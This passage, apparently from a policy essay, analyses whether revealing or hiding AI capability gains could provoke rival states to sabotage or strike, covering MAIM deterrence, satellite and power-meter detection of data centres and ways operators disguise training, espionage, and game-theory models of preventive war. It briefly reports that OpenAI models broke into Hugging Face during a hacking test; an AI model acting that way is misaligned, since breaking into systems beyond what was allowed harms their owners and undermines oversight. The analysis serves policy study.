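Some of MAIM's critics also recommend hiding AI facilities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack: convince the attacker that it would fail, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive. Hiding AI facilities, hardening them and preparing to recover quickly all serve the first. Mazarr likewise suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure. These proposals would conceal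 where the machines are. A country could still tell the world how capable its AI was while leaving its rivals unsure which buildings to hit, so a government worried about a strike has some protection that does not require concealing the gain.

### Would leaders be frightened enough?

Burdette and Demelash built a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applied it to three AGI scenarios. They found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that war was more likely to come from an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from an attempt to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusions.

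A state that already has AGI is more likely to attack one that is about to get it than a lagging state is to attack the leader. One plausible reason is that the state with AGI knows from experience what AGI can do and may be much stronger because of it, while the state without AGI has to guess. If so, the state catching up has more reason to hide its progress than the leader has, although most arguments for concealment are about a leader protecting itself from a frightened rival that lags behind. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a parallel from the 1940s for a different purpose. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, which was then trying to catch up.

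The AI newsletter Import AI sums up the RAND study as saying that AI will make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In the newsletter's view, this leaves experts with an uncomfortable choice. They can explain to policymakers how much AI may change the world, or they can mostly keep quiet and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. The newsletter calls openness the natural answer but does not think it settles the matter. Company announcements raise the same problem, since a demonstration that convinces a government to take AI seriously may also convince it that a rival's AI is worth attacking.

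Leaders would first have to believe that the advantage was very large, which for a nuclear power means large enough to defeat its nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, thinks that AGI will not make this possible. He argues that the attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command computers off any network and find other ways to deliver a bomb. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, raises similar doubts about even an early superintelligence, which would have to neutralise the weapons before other countries noticed and intervened.

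If Fearon is right, an AI lead cannot give a state the ability to launch a disarming strike, which is what its rival fears most. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a strike could lead to preventive action even if the strike were technically impossible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in the same collection of an "imperative to strike first" in a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail. A government that accepted Fearon's argument could be much less alarmed by a rival's AI progress.

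Leaders would also have to believe that the advantage was coming soon. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its benefits taking years to reach factories and armies. No single moment would then give one country absolute control, so leaders would have no obvious occasion for a desperate act. But slow progress also gives a rival more time to act. IAPS thinks that a rise to superintelligence over months or years would probably let China notice and respond, and that only an unexpected jump would take it by surprise. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that if one state pulled ahead gradually, the losing states would see the result coming while they could still interfere.

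A rival has little reason to attack if the gain is very slow and may have no time to attack if it is very fast, so the danger lies at some pace in between. An announcement can also change how much time the rival has. If a company's AI were improving so fast that foreign intelligence would need three months to understand what was happening, and the decisive period lasted four months, an announcement at the start would give a hostile government most of that period to prepare an attack.

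Finally, the advantage would have to last. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived. A government that expects to copy a rival's breakthrough within a few months can treat it as a temporary setback rather than a permanent defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also see danger in the belief that whoever gets AGI first will keep the advantage. They want the United States to make its AI systems resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who wins the race.

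*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended a US government response to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was available. Participants in the same scenario reached different conclusions because they disagreed about what AGI was and what it would do.

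Katzke and Futerman cite a harsher result from a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which the runners-up in a race to radically transformative AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The scenario assumes that such AI arrives and matters enormously, which real leaders may doubt. Players also do not lose a city if they misjudge a rival's response. The result is therefore better evidence of what leaders might consider once they are convinced of AI's importance than of how many will be convinced.

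In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China mathematically as players in a game. When the game is played only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or the spread of dangerous systems. A game played once leaves out much of what restrains actual governments, which have to keep dealing with each other afterward.

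Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence of it or experience with it. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think either country might take that risk rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion.

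The word "evidently" is important for a company deciding what to reveal, because most of the factors that discourage an attack in this account depend on ignorance or doubt, which a convincing announcement would reduce. The announcement would not remove the nuclear weapons, however, or make sabotage more effective. Rendall and colleagues also describe a less direct route to war through Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose political status is already disputed. An AI race could make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war, even if neither side had planned to attack a data centre.

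### How governments have read AI gains so far

Governments tend to see foreign AI in terms of national power, even when a private company builds it. Chinese military researchers saw American state power in AlphaGo, although it only played a board game. Officials in Beijing had more reason to worry about Claude Mythos Preview, but no public evidence suggests that either reaction moved China towards sabotage or a strike.

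American analysts read Chinese statements in much the same way. In July 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, Xi Jinping gave a speech presenting Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the speech as a declaration that China intended to dominate the United States in the AI race. CSIS then ran an exercise with members of two congressional committees on how to strengthen American cyber defences. Strengthening defences is one of many things a frightened government can do short of attacking, and most of them are cheaper than an attack.

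Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, even though it proclaims a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the idea of a Chinese race for lasting dominance has been created and promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. Some of them may believe it, while others may gain from exaggerating the threat. Mazarr similarly finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

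This makes an attack in the near future less likely, but it depends on opinions, which can change faster than a country can move its data centres. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could force one side to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

The clearest call for an attack comes from the American side. The analyst Stokes argues that Washington should consider extreme measures if China makes a surprise breakthrough that brings it AGI first or nearly so. These include military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before it is finished. Stokes adds that US agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risks. Although this is one analyst's proposal and not government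 policy, a Chinese developer that read it would have a better-documented reason to hide a breakthrough than any American company has had so far.

### When disclosure would be dangerous

An announcement would provoke an attack only if the rival learned something new from it. If foreign spies already know that a company's experiments take three days instead of a month, their government learns little from a press release. The press release may still add pressure to act, because a government that has quietly tolerated a threat can find it harder to do nothing once its own public knows.

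The rival would also have to believe that the gain would soon lead to a large and lasting advantage. Better performance on a mathematics problem does not show this. Rapid improvement of AI by AI is stronger evidence, and it would alarm the rival more if the developer's government had taken over the project or talked about using it to dominate others.

There would also have to be something left for an attack to stop. Once a system exists, its developer can keep copies in several places, so destroying one data centre will not destroy the system. A process of improvement that still needs months of computing is a better target. Announcing a finished model, even an impressive one, may therefore be less provocative than announcing how quickly the next one is coming. Anthropic presented Mythos as a dangerous tool, not as the product of AI-accelerated research. The invented company's cut from a month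 to three days would worry a rival far more, because it affects everything the company builds next.

An attack would also have to look better than the alternatives. A rival can try to catch up, steal the system or strengthen its defences, and it will prefer those if it has time. To attack, it must also believe that sabotage or a strike would work and that it could survive the response. These conditions favour hacking over bombing when the target is a nuclear power.

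If each of these four conditions had an even chance of holding, and they were independent, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time. But they are likely to occur together, because the same evidence that gives a government new information may also convince it that the advantage will be decisive, that catching up is hopeless and that it must act within weeks. The risk from disclosure could therefore stay small through years of ordinary announcements and then rise sharply with one piece of news about an intelligence explosion. Disclosure would also become riskier for a country close behind the leader if the leader already had AGI and learned that its monopoly was about to end.

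## Could a large AI project stay hidden from a rival state?

Concealment can prevent an attack only if foreign intelligence services fail to find out what the developer is hiding. A large AI project needs buildings, electricity, chips and people, which leave traces that even journalists can follow. These traces mostly show the project's size. A rival finds it harder to learn how capable the AI has become, and usually learns it later.

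| What a rival can watch | What it reveals | When (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Existence and scale | Often a year or more before the machines run |
| Power and cooling | Scale, and whether the site is active | From permits before opening, from heat afterwards |
| Chip purchases | Scale and ownership | Around delivery, or earlier if tenders are public |
| Staff movements | Existence, with a hint of purpose | Months ahead, for someone watching the right people |
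| Published research | Methods and some capability | Months late, and only what the developer publishes |
| Product quality | Capability of released systems | On release, so weeks to many months late |
| Leaks | Anything, in fragments | Unpredictable |
| Cyber-espionage | Possibly purpose, capability and pace | Within days, if the spies keep their access |

### Finding the buildings

The biggest AI data centres are about as hard to hide as a power station. xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Its successor, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts by September 2026. A government project could be far larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes one with the computing power of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 that New York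 City uses on average.

Epoch, a research group, estimates the size of such sites from public material. For one Meta data centre, it combined land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and satellite and aerial pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside limits how many chips can run inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that Google's site in Nebraska holds the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and projects 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. A foreign government with its own satellites could presumably do at least as well, and it would have two years' notice of the expansion. Companies can also buy this kind of analysis. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions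 a model that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells for business intelligence.

Outsiders have used public records in China as well. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew on investment approvals, tenders and company filings to describe plans for about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more projected computing capacity than the official targets. Both reports describe plans, and a planned data centre may never open or may open without the chips its owners wanted.

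Chips are harder to locate than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. But the facilities Epoch had identified housed only 15 percent of the total, partly because it had looked only for large sites.

Satellite images work well for identifying data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs cooling equipment normally seen on much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Electricity records are less helpful because many other sites also draw steady power day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of data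 centres above 10 megawatts at about 500 worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have a similar pattern of use.

### The odds of hiding a data centre

Nobody seems to have published a single probability that a rival would detect a secret AI project. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide from a determined search, but they cannot rule out that one could stay hidden. They estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner, which gives a rough ceiling for the largest hidden cluster. Their sources are public, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

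The AI Futures Project gives a more precise estimate, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, for a scenario in which the United States and China agree to restrain AI development. If China began competently diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving Washington "unambiguous evidence of violation". The share is small largely because about 99 percent of AI computing in the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, takes place in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

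A small share of computing power could still support a big project. The commenter's median estimate, before any allowance for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than seven times what Google has in Omaha now. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million by early 2029. It predicts that a covert project would progress slowly against competition on that scale and that the United States would very likely find it.

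This estimate assumes that Washington competently carries out policies it has not adopted, so a search today would probably do worse. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard. A government might want that much before denouncing a treaty partner but could settle for less when deciding whether to hack a suspicious data centre.

### Scale is not purpose

These estimates concern hidden buildings, which a private developer would not need. The invented company whose experiments now take three days instead of a month could do all its work in publicly known data centres. Suppose it moves chips from serving customers to research, raising the research share from 20 percent to 60 percent. Its research computing triples, but its buildings and cooling equipment stay the same and its electricity bill hardly changes.

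Epoch's entry on Omaha estimates the site's power to the megawatt but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user, even though nobody there is known to be hiding anything. Thermal images do not settle such questions. SatVu (2025), which sells them, released one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, to show that it could see activity inside. That data centre belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and an equally active AI data centre might look much the same from orbit.

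Analysts therefore tend to infer a project's purpose from the organisations involved in it. Strider and SCSP found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in China's AI data-centre programme had documented ties to the army, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. Such ties justify a closer look, but a firm that supplies the army can also supply banks. An implausible explanation of how computing power was used can also be a clue. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations.

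A rival could learn more with a meter on the site's power supply. During training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of work in step, so the site's power use has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for that rhythm and tested it on simulated data. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective of eight disguises, it still caught at least 87 percent over a full day, with an even lower false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, an operator using that disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

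But the meter has to take at least two readings a second, and a foreign state would normally need the operator's consent or a break-in to get them. Even with a perfect meter, a rival would learn only whether the chips were training a model or running one. A company that had automated its research would do a lot of both, and the power readings from an AI agent designing experiments would probably look like those from an agent doing a customer's accounts.

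Better algorithms leave a rival even less to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that improvements in algorithms and data rapidly raise what a developer can achieve with a fixed amount of computing, so they want to restrict some research as well as the size of training runs. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research appears harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have looked for in the past. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few of them.

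Agencies would therefore start by identifying the people likely to be doing such research and watching them. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that a rival superpower would track the movements of well-known researchers, and that these movements and the project's energy use could make secrecy futile. A rival that noticed twenty prominent researchers leaving their jobs for the same unnamed employer would have good evidence of a project, but would not know whether it was succeeding.

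### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems at mathematics and coding and had cost much less to develop. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) recounts that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading American AI developers, said R1 had surprised them. The intelligence agencies apparently gave no adequate warning.

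DeepSeek had not hidden its progress. About a month before it released R1, it published the model R1 was built on, along with a technical report that included the cost of the final training run. Anyone who read the report could have seen that the company was getting unusually good results from modest equipment.

Counting chips would not have helped much. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for R1's training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would do about 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second and could have finished the training in about a million seconds, or twelve days. A site of that size is near the lower limit of what analysts can reliably pick out from satellite images.

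The case has limits as a guide to secret projects. The surprise was how cheaply a follower could catch up, not how far a leader had pulled away, and it ended quickly because DeepSeek let everyone download R1. If the company had kept the model for its own use, American officials might have gone on underestimating it for months. Still, if a published advance can surprise a government, its analysts may be even more likely to miss one that the developer keeps secret.

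### The observability critique

An AI Frontiers critique uses R1 to argue against MAIM, which depends on each state noticing when its rival is getting dangerously close to superintelligence. According to the critique, states should still track chips, computing power and data centres, but these are weak proxies for progress because new algorithms, new model designs, more efficient use of data, talent and energy could matter as much.

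Detection is harder if progress comes in bursts, because a developer could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what had happened. A rival would also have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing frontier models, some across several sites, and more in Europe. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development is less centralised, but the tools do not exist yet.

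Spying is the obvious way to uncover a hidden project, but it is risky. An intelligence service that breaks into a laboratory to check its progress can also steal its methods, and the victim cannot easily tell which the service came to do. The superpowers tolerated some espionage during the Cold War, but botched spying missions still nearly caused dangerous escalations.

A state that can't see a rival's AI work clearly may raise a false alarm or miss a real threat. In the critique's example of a false alarm, American analysts notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. In the example of a missed threat, American agencies fail to detect a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

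False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival company has entered an intelligence explosion. It then sees the company cut back its customers' access, perhaps because it wants the chips for research. If companies would make such cuts in 60 percent of intelligence explosions but also in 20 percent of ordinary years, say because of a chip shortage, the chance of an explosion rises only to 25 percent, so three in four such alarms would be false. The government might act anyway if it thinks it would lose its independence by missing a real one.

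Some observers already suspect secret AI projects on thin evidence. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge military construction site could accommodate a secret AI campus. The post concedes that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, then adds that a government with a covert programme would naturally hide the evidence. Intelligence agencies may not share this commentator's speculation, but such reasoning leaves the suspected state with no way to look innocent.

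According to the AI Frontiers critique, states are also likely to understate their progress. China might release false information to make its AI look weaker, which would be rational because it wants both to avoid sabotage and to win the race. This would destabilise MAIM, especially if the United States detected the deception. The critique does not mention that once analysts know a rival has good reason to fake poor results, they will also find it harder to believe poor results that are real.

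### What spies can see anyway

Much of this critique matters less if foreign intelligence services can read the laboratories' internal messages. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) found that security at frontier laboratories had improved somewhat but "remains completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks", as quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The paper also warns that Chinese components in American data centres could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. The US Commerce Department drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment to these data centres, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing, according to the national security publication Lawfare.

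IAPS also thinks the United States probably lacks the security to stop China tracking technical work inside American AI projects. If so, the invented company would struggle to hide the fall from a month to three days, the most alarming fact about its project. Its staff would certainly discuss the change, and a spy who could read their messages would learn of it within days. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project obtained similar technical secrets without using computers.

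Theft may be the only way to check some of what a company does announce. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that outsiders could not try out Claude Mythos Preview, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A stolen copy would show how capable the model was when it was stolen, but the thief would need continued access to the company's systems to learn how fast its successors were improving.

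That would be hard for an intelligence service, and one that gained access might still not understand what it found. IAPS notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might dismiss accurate reports of American progress. Predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is also much harder than tracking its development, as the company's own staff would know.

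AI Frontiers calls Western laboratories' security "shockingly lax" but thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate, because an authoritarian state can watch its own people more closely. The models that Chinese companies publish only partly make up for this, so the observability critique applies most strongly to American monitoring of China. American policy groups seem to agree that monitoring needs to improve. The think tank IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring AI computing, without relying on the other side's cooperation. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, but warns that AGI's arrival may be neither distinct nor observable.

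### Known to exist, unknown in progress

A rival will most likely know that the project exists and roughly how much computing power it has, but not how far it has progressed. To keep the project completely secret, a developer would have to hide something the size of a power station and the people who work there. The rival would have full visibility only if its spies stayed inside the right company, got the right documents and persuaded their government to believe them. With good espionage, China would come closer to full visibility than the United States would. Either complete secrecy or full visibility is possible, but a developer can't safely plan on either.

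The rival's uncertainty would also grow at the worst time, because a government that can judge only released models falls further behind as research speeds up. If AI research inside the company became ten times faster, the nine-month delay at the top of Kokotajlo's range would hide seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. The rival's satellite pictures would still be just as good, and it might estimate the company's computing power quite accurately. It would know that the company had enough computing power for an intelligence explosion, but not whether one had begun.

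## Can secrecy itself bring on an attack?

A rival may be able to count a company's chips but not tell whether an intelligence explosion has begun. If its spies find no sign of one, the rival has to judge whether there is nothing to find or they have missed it. Political scientists have built several formal models of this problem. The models were designed for armies and nuclear weapons, so their fit to AI needs checking, but they show how hiding a gain can provoke the attack that the hider feared, and how it can also lead to an attack on a state with nothing to hide.

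In the earlier example of the commitment problem, one state was going to grow stronger whatever anyone did, and better information could not have helped. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power instead happen because a state chooses to invest in its military. If a rival can see that choice, the threat of attack is enough to prevent the investment without a war. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the capability once it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack without proof, which is how Debs and Monteiro explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

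### A gamble on both sides

The model has two states, a target that may invest in a new capability and a deterrer that may attack to stop it. Four numbers describe their situation, and the first three are shares of whatever the states are dividing, such as territory or influence.

- *E* is the power shift, meaning the extra share that the target could demand once it had the capability, discounted because it comes later.
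- *C* is the total cost of war, meaning what the two states together would lose by fighting.
- *k* is what the target pays to invest.
- *p* is the probability that the deterrer detects an investment if the target makes one.

The target first decides whether to invest. The deterrer then either gets proof of an investment or sees nothing, and it never gets false proof. It then either attacks, which prevents any investment from producing the capability, or offers the target a share. If the target has invested and the deterrer does not attack, the target gains the capability in the second period and the deterrer has to concede the extra *E*.

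The deterrer makes the offers and gives the target only as much as the target could get by fighting. The deterrer therefore keeps everything that peace saves, so it would lose all of *C* by attacking. If *E* is below *C*, it would rather accept a stronger target than fight. The target can then invest openly, provided the capability is worth more than it costs, and the deterrer will not attack.

If *E* exceeds *C*, the deterrer will attack whenever it has proof that the target has invested. The target can gain only if the deterrer misses the investment, so its expected gain is at most (1 − *p*)*E*. If that is no more than *k*, the target does not invest. The deterrer knows this, so it takes a lack of proof as a sign that the target has not invested, and peace holds.

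The danger arises when *E* exceeds *C* and (1 − *p*)*E* exceeds *k*, because no predictable behaviour is then stable. If the target always invested, the deterrer would always attack, and the investment would be wasted. But if the target never invested, the deterrer would never attack without proof, so the target could profit by investing and hoping to escape notice. In the only stable outcome, the target sometimes invests, and the deterrer sometimes attacks even when it sees no sign of investment.

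Debs and Monteiro (2016), in the appendix to *Known Unknowns*, derive how often each does so. Call *r* the probability that a deterrer that sees nothing stays its hand. The target gets *E* only if it escapes both detection and an attack on suspicion, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*r*. It is willing to gamble only if that expected gain exactly equals its cost, so

*r* = *k* / [(1 − *p*)*E*].

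The deterrer, for its part, is willing to gamble only if its suspicion makes an attack exactly worth the cost. If it thinks there is a chance *s* that the target has invested, an attack saves it *sE* on average, so *s* must equal *C*/*E*. Working backwards from that level of suspicion gives the probability *q* that the target invests:

*q* = 1 / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*E*/*C*].

Suppose that *E* is 0.5, *C* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.05, and that the deterrer detects half of all investments. Then *r* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.57. In 1,000 encounters, the target invests 571 times. The deterrer gets proof in 286 of them and attacks. It sees nothing in the other 714 encounters, but still attacks in four out of five of them, or 571. Of the 857 total attacks, 343, or 40 percent, are mistaken attacks on a target that had not invested.

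| Chance of detection (*p*) | Target invests | Deterrer holds back when it sees nothing | Chance of attack | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 14% |
| 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 2% |
| 0.9 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |

As detection improves, the target invests more often, until it suddenly stops investing. It invests more often because a deterrer with good intelligence finds silence more reassuring, and the target can take advantage of that. In each of the first four rows, a deterrer that has seen nothing thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a hidden investment, because *C*/*E* is 0.4.

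Raising the probability of detection, *p*, from 0 to 0.89 lowers the chance of attack only from 90 to 79 percent, but raising it to 0.9 eliminates the risk. The sudden drop occurs where *p* equals 1 − *k*/*E*, the point at which a hidden investment no longer repays its cost. A country that became slightly more transparent every year might therefore see almost no reduction in the danger for a long time and wrongly conclude that transparency did not work.

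Partial visibility does protect targets that have not invested, though. The chance that an encounter ends in a mistaken attack falls from 54 percent with no detection to 12 percent when the probability of detection is 0.8, and to about 1 percent when it is 0.89. The total chance of attack hardly changes, because the deterrer instead attacks targets that have invested.

These percentages are not forecasts. They are high because the example assumes the power shift would be two and a half times as bad for the deterrer as a war. Against a nuclear-armed target, *C* might well be larger than *E*, and the chance of attack would then be zero no matter how secretive the target was.

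Sabotage costs the deterrer less than war, and Hendrycks and colleagues base their deterrence regime on the "relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project". If *C* is halved to 0.1 in the example, with detection at one half, the chance of attack barely changes, from 86 to 83 percent. But the deterrer then needs only a 20 percent suspicion to act, and the share of attacks that are mistaken rises from 40 to 64 percent. The lower *C* makes the target more cautious about investing and the deterrer less careful about whom it attacks. If the sabotage only delayed the project, and so saved the deterrer only half of *E*, the deterrer would again need a 40 percent suspicion.

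Debs and Monteiro find a similar effect when they let the game continue indefinitely. The longer an attack sets the target back, the wider the range of situations in which war is possible. Within that range, war becomes less likely, but a larger share of wars are mistaken. In this version, the deterrer can also pay the target not to build. This bargain can fail even between very patient states, because the more the deterrer has to pay, the more attractive it becomes to disarm the target by attacking instead.

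In the short game, only the deterrer has a reason to invest in better detection. In the gambling region, the target does no better on average than if it had never invested, so it gains nothing from secrecy. The deterrer does exactly as badly as if it always went to war, which is 0.2 worse than under peace. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to push detection over the threshold, while the target gains nothing by helping. This result depends on the deterrer making all the offers. A target with more bargaining power would share in the benefits of peace and have its own reason to be visible.

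### Why keep a rival guessing?

States can often prove their strength. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, gives historical examples of leaders who did so without losing much by it. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. If a state can prove its strength with so little loss, its continued silence is at least partly a choice.

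In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) explain why a state might choose secrecy even though the resulting uncertainty can lead to war. In their models, two states begin with no secrets from each other. They then decide how much to invest in their armed forces, bargain over a dispute, and fight if the bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength.

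An invented case with a single arming state shows how this can happen. Suppose the state could win 30 by fighting without new weapons and 40 with them, and the weapons cost 5. If its rival were sure the state had armed, the rival would offer 40 to avoid war, but then the state could secretly skip the weapons, save the 5 and collect the 40. If the rival were sure the state had not armed, it would offer 30, and the state could secretly arm, refuse the offer and fight for a net 35. So the rival can't be sure of either, and any offer between 30 and 40 may be too low for a state that has armed.

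A weak state may want its rival to think it might be strong, whereas the target in Debs and Monteiro's model wants its rival to believe it has built nothing. An American government bargaining with China over Taiwan might welcome Beijing's suspicion that it had a powerful AI system in reserve, whether or not it did. That suspicion could lead Beijing to improve its offer or to act before the system was ready. A laboratory with disappointing results could add to the same fear just by not publishing them.

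The state may not know its own strength either. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to find out privately how well it would do in a war, for instance through a secret exercise or weapons test. Its rival then makes an offer without knowing whether the state has tested. If testing is very expensive, the state doesn't test, both sides remain equally ignorant, and they stay at peace. If testing is cheap, the state always tests, and war follows only if it turns out too strong to accept the offer. The risk of war is highest at moderate costs, when the rival cannot infer from the cost whether the state has tested. The rival may then make a low offer suited to a state that knows its own strength, and a state that hasn't tested may reject it and fight.

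AI developers run private tests of this sort all the time, and some tests of military value would probably be neither trivially cheap nor prohibitively expensive. A rival would then be unsure what the system can do and whether its owner knows. But private testing can also help keep the peace. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that a state may discover it is weaker than it thought and accept an offer it would otherwise have refused. For example, a government might become easier to bargain with if it secretly tested a much-praised AI system for war planning and found it unreliable.

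### How silence turns into suspicion

In Debs and Monteiro's short game, the deterrer gets one look at the target, but in practice a government watches a foreign project for years. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a nuclear programme that advances partly by luck while another state tries to follow its progress. The programme must complete two stages to produce a weapon. In each period, the watcher either learns which stage the programme has reached or learns nothing. If the expected loss of power is large enough, the watcher tolerates a programme in the first stage but attacks once it knows the programme has reached the second.

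The watcher may also attack after hearing nothing for too long, because its estimate of the programme's progress rises with every silent period. Let *a* be the chance that a programme passes the first stage in a given period, and *b* the chance that it passes the second. *F* is the chance that it is still in the first stage after *i* silent periods, and *S* the chance that it is in the second. The formula in Bas and Coe's online appendix is equivalent to these three steps, starting from *F* = 1 and *S* = 0:

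*F*(*i*) = (1 − *a*) × *F*(*i* − 1)

*S*(*i*) = (1 − *b*) × [*S*(*i* − 1) + *a* × *F*(*i* − 1)]

suspicion = *S*(*i*) / [*F*(*i*) + *S*(*i*)]

For the invented company, the first stage is the time before it automates its research, and the second is the time between automation and a capability that its rival cannot tolerate. Suppose the rival believes that *a* is 0.2 per quarter and *b* is 0.1. After one quarter without news, it thinks there is an 18 percent chance that the company has automated its research. That rises to 32 percent after two such quarters, 43 percent after three and 52 percent after four. The rival has grown more suspicious simply because time has passed, and the company may have done nothing new that year.

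A rival that attacked after four silent quarters would be mistaken nearly half the time, because the company would still be in the first stage. One trustworthy report that the company had not yet automated its research would have reset the rival's suspicion to zero. An honest company with modest results therefore has good reason to disclose them regularly, since each report goes out of date.

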